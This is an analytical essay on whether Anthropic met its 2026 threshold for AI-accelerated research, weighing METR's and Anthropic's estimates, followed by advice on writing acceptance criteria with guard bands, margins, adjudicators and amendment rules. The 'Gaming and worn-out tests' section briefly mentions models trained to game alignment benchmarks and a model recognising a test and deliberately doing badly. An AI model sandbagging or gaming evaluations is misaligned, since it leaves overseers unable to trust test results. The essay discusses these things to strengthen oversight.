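The version of the policy that applied in both months took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it didn't think it was close to doing. Or its models could start making "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.

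The dispute is about the doubling, which has four conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" it.
2. The comparison is both with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. It must be plausible that automating research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
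4. If the trend continued, it would have to be likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes. The company's February argument relied on the staff survey about replacing entry-level researchers. As METR (2026) objected, that argument did not account for AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. A threshold based on the pace of research covers that possibility.

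### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

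METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since "less than two" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.1. In the public report, Anthropic did warn that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

On 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". This may not contradict Anthropic's report. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. If both put the chance that it had been crossed at 30%, Anthropic could write "not yet" and METR could write "plausible" while differing only in emphasis.

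The same day, METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

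Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, warning that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it amended the filing to admit that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it declared the threshold met. The company based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

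| Source | Date | Period or models covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | 14 August | Models of 15 July | Not crossed |
| METR's review of that report | 5 November | Models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| METR's assessment | 5 November | October | About twice the earlier pace |
| Cotra | 6 November | The year to October | Looks crossed |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | That model | Not crossed, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
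| Anthropic's amended filing | 10 November | Expected future models and overall pace | Crossed |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the claims concern different dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based her reading on METR's assessment of October, so she could be right even if Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. She didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Zinner also points out that Anthropic's last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

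Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration may have appeared first in the filing because a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a document.

### Twice which rate?

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as "a year ago". Whether this crosses the threshold depends a good deal on what the earlier pace was and how much AI contributed to it.

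METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that replots METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

But 15 is an average, and the policy also refers to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If Anthropic had once kept up 18 points a year for long enough to count, doubling would take 36 points, and 29 would be only 1.6 times the baseline. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

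The average could also be too high a baseline. If AI tools were already making research 10% faster during the earlier period, progress without them would have been about 14 points a year, and 29 points would be 2.1 times that. A small correction to the baseline in either direction can therefore determine whether Anthropic crossed the threshold.

The 2025 speed-up also makes the baseline unclear, because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused it. If the faster period lasted long enough to count as extended progress without much help from AI, it would become the new baseline, and progress would have to double from that faster rate to cross the threshold. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, but ruling it out requires saying how many months count as "extended".

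### Which scale, and which models?

Even with an agreed baseline, whether progress has doubled depends on the units, and more than one choice of units can be reasonable. Suppose Juniper's error rate on a test falls from 40% to 20% in one year and from 20% to 5% in the next. Yearly progress slowed from 20 percentage points to 15, but it doubled if measured by how many times the error rate halved, from once in the first year to twice in the second.

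METR's index depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Its main estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

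The result also depends on which models are included. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the threshold would be harder to meet, because some of the apparent acceleration would come from correcting an underestimate.

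*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. With only the public models, someone could argue that the Mythos models were a single big step and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

A one-time jump in progress shouldn't meet the threshold. Suppose progress is 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds a further 14. Progress that year is 29 points, or 1.9 times the old pace, but the next year it returns to 15. Anthropic's policy excludes this case because its test is whether the trend would lead to further acceleration. METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller lasting increase, to 1.63 times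 the old pace, also fits the graph quite well.

It makes sense to count unreleased models here because the threshold concerns how fast research moves inside Anthropic, and a model can speed up that research as soon as staff have it. METR therefore dated each model from the day most employees got access to it, which also puts models that were never released on the same timeline as the rest.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

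METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it was quite uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

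If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline for AI alone to account for a doubling.

Anthropic's condition is easier to meet, because it only has to be plausible that AI accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80% easily satisfies this for October. The case for July is less clear, but Anthropic had already written that its models were "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

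"Plausible" applies only to the cause, though. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself, and a person can find an outcome plausible without expecting it. The private report's remark that exceeding two "seems plausible" therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had met the threshold in July.

### Why faster researchers aren't enough

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra uses simple arithmetic to show how much the two can differ.

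In Cotra's model, progress comes from training with more computing power and from finding methods that get more out of that power. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If methods contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3 times.

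Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power are equally important, quadrupling the labour only doubles the rate at which researchers find better methods. To improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast, Anthropic would need 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the guess to about 10 times as much, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

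Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. By Cotra's arithmetic, a twofold increase would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is far below the threshold.

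In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who voted with an emoji may not have thought hard about the difference between 6 and 12. The assumption that labour and computing power matter equally is also a convenient guess. If computing power for experiments matters more than labour, even a twelvefold speed-up might not double progress.

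### Does 1.9 count as crossing?

People who accept an estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.3 to 3 can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2, because they may require different amounts of proof.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| We are confident that we have crossed | Is the low end, 1.3, above 2? | Not crossed |
| Our best estimate is that we have crossed | Is 1.9 at least 2? | Not crossed |
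| We can't rule out that we have crossed | Is the high end, 3, above 2? | Crossed |

If the range always stretched in proportion to the estimate, two companies with the same threshold of a doubling would declare a crossing at different estimates. A company that had to be confident it had crossed would wait until its estimate reached about 2.9, while one that had to declare a crossing unless it could rule one out would do so at about 1.3.

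If we treat METR's narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, which would mean Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A crossing is therefore a serious possibility, but this estimate doesn't establish it.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule for cases of doubt, the threshold would have counted as crossed in August, because a company that privately finds it plausible that it exceeds a limit can't show that it is well below that limit. Anthropic had dropped that rule from its 2026 policy.

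The word "expect" makes it even harder to judge whether Anthropic had met the threshold in July. The word is useful because benchmark results reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But the threshold sets no deadline for the expected doubling. A company that expects a doubling within a month has a better claim to have met the threshold than one that expects it by 2030. In July, Anthropic's central estimate was already just below two, and the company believed AI was helping to sustain the faster trend. If expecting a doubling within a year was enough, Anthropic may well have met the threshold.

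Anthropic probably hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July, judging by the progress it had observed, and its August verdict was defensible. By October, the odds that it had crossed were close to even. If the threshold is judged by expected progress instead, whether Anthropic had crossed it in July depends on what it was forecasting at the time.

### What Anthropic had promised to do

If Anthropic did cross the threshold in July, the delay in saying so made little difference to what its policy required. Its remaining promises to delay a model depended on what competitors were doing, so a doubling in the pace of its own research wouldn't trigger them by itself. In September, while METR was still examining the company's data, Anthropic's chief executive did urge the whole industry to slow down.

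Anthropic's plans for this stage mostly involve monitoring. It wants to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are misaligned. It aims to find more jailbreaks of the safeguards on its released models than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. After declaring the threshold met, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

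The mild consequences may have made the declaration easier. Because no long pause was at stake, Anthropic faced much less of the pressure that Karnofsky had described. It was willing to declare a crossing based on forecasts, before any current model had shown one. But a declaration that leads mainly to more monitoring and reports protects the public less than one that stops a release.

### What the redactions hide

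Readers can't check most of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which are the basis for Anthropic's November determination. Anthropic also hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the continued speed-up to AI are redacted too.

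Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data from METR, which neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The evidence METR did see often had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all the evidence might not have produced agreement. But it would have let other researchers try a different baseline or divide the credit differently between AI and hiring.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone outside Anthropic and METR examine the evidence.

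The company's reason is persuasive for training methods, and perhaps for forecasts that reveal what it plans to build, but much less so for a single ratio. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, and it did not redact the figure of 1.97. If that number was harmless in November, Anthropic could probably have published it in August instead of "not yet by a factor of 2".

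## How can acceptance criteria be written so that they still bind when results arrive?

Anthropic's doubling threshold was more precise than most, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. The wording did not specify which earlier pace to double or how sure the company had to be. Whoever drafts the next threshold can settle such points in advance, using methods already developed for inspecting machine parts and testing drugs.

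### What a complete criterion contains

A complete acceptance criterion has seven parts. If one is missing, someone has to supply it after the results arrive, when they usually know which answer they want.

| Part | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What are we limiting, and at what level? | OpenAI and its critics argued about "long-range autonomy" with no agreed length |
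| Measure | Which test or estimate stands in for the quantity? | The developer can pick a test that its model does badly on |
| Baseline | Compared with what, and on what date? | "Twice as fast" is true of one earlier period and false of another |
| Evidential standard | How sure must we be, and of what? | One reader counts an estimate of 1.9 as a crossing of 2 and another doesn't |
| Decider | Whose verdict counts? | A developer can ask its staff to reconsider only the worrying answers |
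| Consequence | What must happen next, and by when? | A company declares a crossing and then starts "evaluating the implications" |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the rule, and from which model on? | The limit moves eight days before a release |

Drafters easily confuse the quantity they want to limit with the measure they use for it. Kaas and Habli discuss an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. One possible measure is the share of patients in a test dataset whom the system wrongly classifies as ready. But leaving the breathing tube in too long also harms patients, and this measure doesn't count those errors, so a system that never classified anyone as ready would get a perfect score.

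The measure also has to cover the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). If Juniper's criterion specifies the test but not the harness, its developer can lower the score without changing the model.

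### Guard bands

Suppose a steel shaft may be at most 20 mm thick, and an inspector measures 19.99 mm. The shaft may still be too thick, because no gauge is perfect. A 2012 guide (JCGM 106) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international measurement organisations, explains how to handle such cases. The inspector keeps the official limit but accepts or rejects the shaft using a second limit, chosen beforehand, slightly to one side of it. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

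Whether to act above or below the limit depends on which mistake is worse. In one of the guide's examples, police use a speed radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This guard band protects the driver. With a dangerous AI ability, the public needs the protection, so the developer should act before the measured result reaches the limit.

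Suppose a developer must act if AI makes its research at least 2.0 times as fast, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.4, which is roughly the typical size of its random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, only 5% of estimates fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. The developer should therefore act at:

2.0 − 1.645 × 0.4 ≈ 1.34

If the true speed-up is exactly 2.0, the estimate will come out below 1.34, and the developer will miss the crossing, about 5% of the time. Larger speed-ups are harder to miss. The price is a lot of false alarms:

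| True speed-up | Chance of acting if the developer acts at 2.0 | Chance of acting if it acts at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 36% |
| 1.6 | 16% | 74% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2.4 | 84% | 99.6% |

At a speed-up of 1.0, AI isn't accelerating the research at all, yet this developer would still act one time in five. That may be fine if acting means running more tests, but not if it means pausing for a year.

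Reducing measurement error helps more than changing the guard band. If the standard error falls to 0.2, the developer can wait until the estimate reaches 1.67 before acting, and the chance of a false alarm at a true speed-up of 1.2 drops from 36% to about 1%. The guard band therefore gives the developer a reason to make its tests more precise, whereas a rule of "act once we are confident" would let it avoid acting by keeping them imprecise.

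All these figures assume that the developer knows the standard error, makes one estimate, and uses an unbiased test. The chance of missing a true speed-up of 2.0 rises from 5% to about 13% if the test reads 0.2 too low, or to about 14% if the developer instead runs an unbiased test three times and acts only when all three results are above 1.34. If the standard error is always 20% of the true speed-up, which is 0.4 at 2.0, the cutoff should be about 1.44.

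For AI, much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of method rather than chance. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. A standard error that leaves out such choices makes the guard band too narrow, so the criterion should list the sources of error to include.

The chance that a passing model is really over the limit can be higher or lower than the 5%, because it also depends on how many models are close to the limit. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a true speed-up of 2.0 and the other 90 have 1.0. About 0.5 of the ten and 72 of the ninety will pass, so fewer than 1% of the passing models are over the limit. If 90 of the 100 have a speed-up of 2.0, the figure is about 36%. A pass therefore becomes less reassuring as more models get close to the limit, even if the test stays equally good.

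### How much worse is "no worse"?

A developer may want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. Drug companies make a similar claim in non-inferiority trials. When a good treatment exists, doctors usually can't ethically give seriously ill patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. They test whether the new drug is worse by more than a margin set before the trial.

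Suppose 10% of untreated patients die, but only 6% of those who take the old drug. A margin that allowed the new drug's death rate to be 4 percentage points higher than the old drug's would let a useless drug pass. Researchers therefore look at earlier trials for the smallest benefit they can count on from the old drug, say 3 points, and let the new drug lose only part of it, often half. The margin is then 1.5 points. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in death rate is below 1.5 points.

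This puts the burden of proof on the company. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the drug will probably fail. If the rule were "no significant difference from the old drug", a small trial would help the drug pass.

Companies can still abuse the method by choosing a generous margin. SPORTIF V, a trial published in 2005, compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin in people at risk of stroke. The margin was 2 extra strokes or clots a year per 100 patients. The designers had expected about 3 per 100 in the warfarin group, but the rate was only 1.2, so even a drug with more than twice that rate would have been within the margin. Ximelagatran passed with a rate of 1.6, although the confidence interval included nearly twice the warfarin rate. US regulators refused to approve it because of liver damage as well as doubts about the margin.

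When a trial fails to show that a drug is better, researchers can also choose a margin afterwards and call the drug "non-inferior." Careless trials are a subtler problem, because the two groups will look alike if many patients in both stop taking their pills. Similarly, a tester who gives two versions of the AI model Juniper too little time to finish any attack will find no difference between them.

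The European code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model rests on a non-inferiority claim without a numerical margin. Suppose a regulator adds a margin, so that Juniper 2 may write working ransomware at most 1 percentage point more often than Juniper 1, the reference model. If each model succeeds in 4% of 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to nearly 4 points, which exceeds the margin, so Juniper 2 fails. At the same success rates, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts with each model to pass.

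The regulator should also limit the relative increase. If Juniper 1 turns out to succeed at writing ransomware only 0.5% of the time, a margin of 1 percentage point would let its successor succeed three times as often. The regulator should also compare Juniper 3 with Juniper 1, not just with Juniper 2, or the success rate could rise by a point with every release.

### Early warnings and doubtful readings

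A developer can set a warning level below the limit to give itself time to prepare. Suppose strong safeguards must be in place before Juniper can complete 400 of 1,000 simulated attacks, its score rises by about 25 a month, and the safeguards take six months to build. The warning level should be 400 − 6 × 25 = 250. If progress doubles to 50 a month, a warning at 250 gives only three months' notice. A new model could also score 410 when the previous one scored 240, crossing both levels at once, so the developer needs a plan for that case.

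METR found that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent, because a good warning comes while the risk is still low. A company that treats reporting a crossing as an admission of danger will be reluctant to report one, and the warning will come late.

Acceptance criteria can also include a clause for ambiguous wording, under which a model counts as having crossed a threshold if it has done so on any reasonable reading of the rule. Such a clause would probably have required OpenAI to apply its extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI had called its own framework "ambiguous". The clause resolves unclear wording against whoever drafted it, as courts do with unclear contracts.

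But "reasonable" is itself vague, and a determined critic could argue that a model that explains how passwords work has "cyber capabilities". The clause therefore seems best suited to minor consequences such as further tests, and someone other than the developer or the critic needs to decide which readings are reasonable.

### Who decides what the words mean?

An outside adjudicator could rule on whether a result meets a criterion without deciding whether the model is dangerous. If a person solved one login puzzle during an otherwise automatic attack, the adjudicator would decide only whether the attack counts as "without human help". A lawyer with a technical adviser could make that ruling in two weeks. The adjudicator should publish the reasons so that the next developer knows how the rule applies. The model should stay unreleased until the ruling, because otherwise the developer would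 gain from delaying it.

AI companies haven't given outsiders this power. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic's 2026 policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its risk reports. The company has since given reviewers more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff members, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The update also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

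Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

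This is a strong objection to relying on METR as a regulator. It matters less for a reviewer whose main power is to publish its findings, as long as the developer can't block publication, so the right to publish is as important as access.

Those rights have changed quickly. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), outside testers of an Anthropic model could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, keeps control of its analysis and write-up, but shows developers its reports first so they can identify confidential business information for redaction. OpenAI says its outside testing includes a "confidentiality and accuracy review".

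Anthropic could still have blocked the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work before the new arrangement and expected different terms in future. Under the new terms, it has no veto. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, a Ukrainian news report). But Anthropic still decides whether something falls into a category, as EconoTimes points out.

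METR published an account of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, and its November reports show how the approach works in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the reports, which is much broader than the new categories. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could therefore see how much was missing, though METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

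A better criterion could name the facts that nobody may redact. These should include the figure that the developer compares with the limit, its range of uncertainty, and the baseline. Anything else could still be redacted, with the adjudicator ruling on disputes. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, and paying for such an adjudicator would be a good use of public money.

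### Changing the rule without changing the result

Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure they will receive it. An AI developer could similarly apply looser thresholds only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change, and apply stricter thresholds at once. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have applied its relaxed security standard of May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, only to later models.

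The developer could exploit the rule by calling a new model an update of an old one, or by stopping a training run and restarting it the day after the change. The criterion should define when training begins and add a delay of, say, six months. Companies can often predict their next results, so the delay won't remove every suspicion, but it will make it much harder to tailor a change to one model.

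Sometimes a rule is faulty. If a bug in the test software marks every failed attack as a success, it would be silly to hold back a model for six months. The adjudicator could allow an immediate correction if the developer shows that the bug would have needed fixing regardless of the model's score.

Developers should also keep superseded criteria public, beside the results they were meant to apply to. METR did something similar when Anthropic planned to correct its February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it.

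### Safety cases

Some engineers prefer not to rely on a fixed test. In industries such as railways and petrochemicals, regulators used to respond to accidents by writing detailed technical requirements. Kaas and Habli describe how this encouraged "box ticking", with companies putting more effort into compliance than into understanding their risks. Many regulators now ask for a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context.

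Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage was an early safety case for an AI model. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the 60-page report took six months and information from hundreds of people. Assessing a model in actual use exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a good reason to practise before anything depends on the outcome. Anthropic (2025) treated the report as practice. It had determined that Claude Opus 4 didn't cross the relevant threshold, so the report was not yet "load-bearing" under its policy.

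The pilot has some features worth copying. It gives a cutoff date for its evidence, 20 August 2025, about two months before Anthropic finished the text, and it specifies which future models its conclusion covers. It also explains that "very low but not negligible" means the models pose no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. But this explanation, which METR quotes, is also vague because it relies on the word "significant". A defined term needs a number, or at least one example that meets the definition and one that doesn't.

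A safety case can't replace an acceptance criterion. If nobody has set a limit, the people writing the case decide what "acceptably safe" means after they have seen the evidence. The two work together if the criterion sets the limit and the safety case argues that the model is below it. Kaas and Habli stress that the conclusion of a safety case can turn out to be false. So the developer should state beforehand which findings would make it withdraw the case, such as a successful attack by a route that the case had ruled out.

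### Gaming and worn-out tests

Anyone who knows exactly how a test works can prepare for it. Cotra warns that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Publishing a limit of 400 attacks also gives the developer a reason to stop at 399.

But vague criteria can be gamed too. A developer can quickly reinterpret "low risk", while getting a model to do well on a test without making it safer takes work and may leave traces. The developer can also publish the quantity, the limit and the scoring method without seeing the attacks used in the test. If an outside reviewer keeps the 1,000 attacks secret and replaces some of them each time, the developer knows what is being tested but can't train the model on them. This works less well if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, so the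 reviewer should also compare the test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Even an honestly run test eventually stops being informative, because models get close to the top score. *wunan's shortform* quotes a commentator's complaint that all the AI research tests in an Anthropic safety report were near this limit, known as saturation. Staff surveys don't saturate in the same way, but their answers are easier to doubt, as METR found with Anthropic's survey.

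A criterion can allow for tests wearing out by fixing the quantity to be measured for years, but each test only for as long as it works. The old and new tests should overlap, because if both give the same verdicts on several earlier models, people have some reason to trust the new test on the next one. The criterion also needs a default for the period when no good test exists. A default of "crossed" gives the developer a strong reason to develop a replacement early, whereas with "not crossed" the developer benefits from letting the test wear out. The drawback of "crossed" is that the developer may sometimes have to hold back a harmless model because the replacement is late.

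### One vague rule, rewritten

Koessler and colleagues' example of a threshold without numbers was "Only proceed if risk is deemed low". Here is how Juniper's developer might rewrite it for cyberattacks, with invented figures:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | All our models together may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $100 million or more. |
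| Baseline | The comparison is with the tools available on 1 January 2027, including rivals' models. This date stays the same until 2030. |
| Measure | The model attempts 1,000 simulated attacks that the outside reviewer has kept secret, once each, with the best harness available. An attack counts even if a person solved a login puzzle. Our risk model equates the 0.5-point limit with an average score of 400. |
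| Evidential standard | We act at a score of 375, so that we miss a model with a true average of 400 at most about 5% of the time. |
| Decider | The reviewer scores the test and publishes the score. An adjudicator settles disputes about wording within 14 days, and the model stays unreleased until then. |
| Consequence | At 250, we tell our board and start building safeguards. At 375, we don't release the model until two safeguards that share no components have each stopped 99% of the reviewer's attempts to misuse it. |
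| Amendment rule | Stricter rules apply at once. Looser rules apply only to models whose training begins at least six months after we publish them. If any model scores above 900, the test expires, and we treat new models as over the limit until the reviewer approves another test. |

The figure of 375 comes from the same calculation as before. If a model has a 40% chance of completing each attack, the standard error of the number it completes is about 15.5, and 400 − 1.645 × 15.5 is about 374.5. This margin allows only for chance variation in the test, so the developer should choose a lower number if the risk model itself is doubtful.

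Suppose Juniper now scores 381, and a person solved a login puzzle in ten of the attacks. Under "only proceed if risk is deemed low", its developer could leave out those ten, report 371, and call the risk low. Under the new rule, the ten attacks count, and the developer cannot release Juniper until the model has both safeguards. If the developer thinks 375 is too strict, it can publish a higher threshold the same day, but that threshold will apply only to later models.
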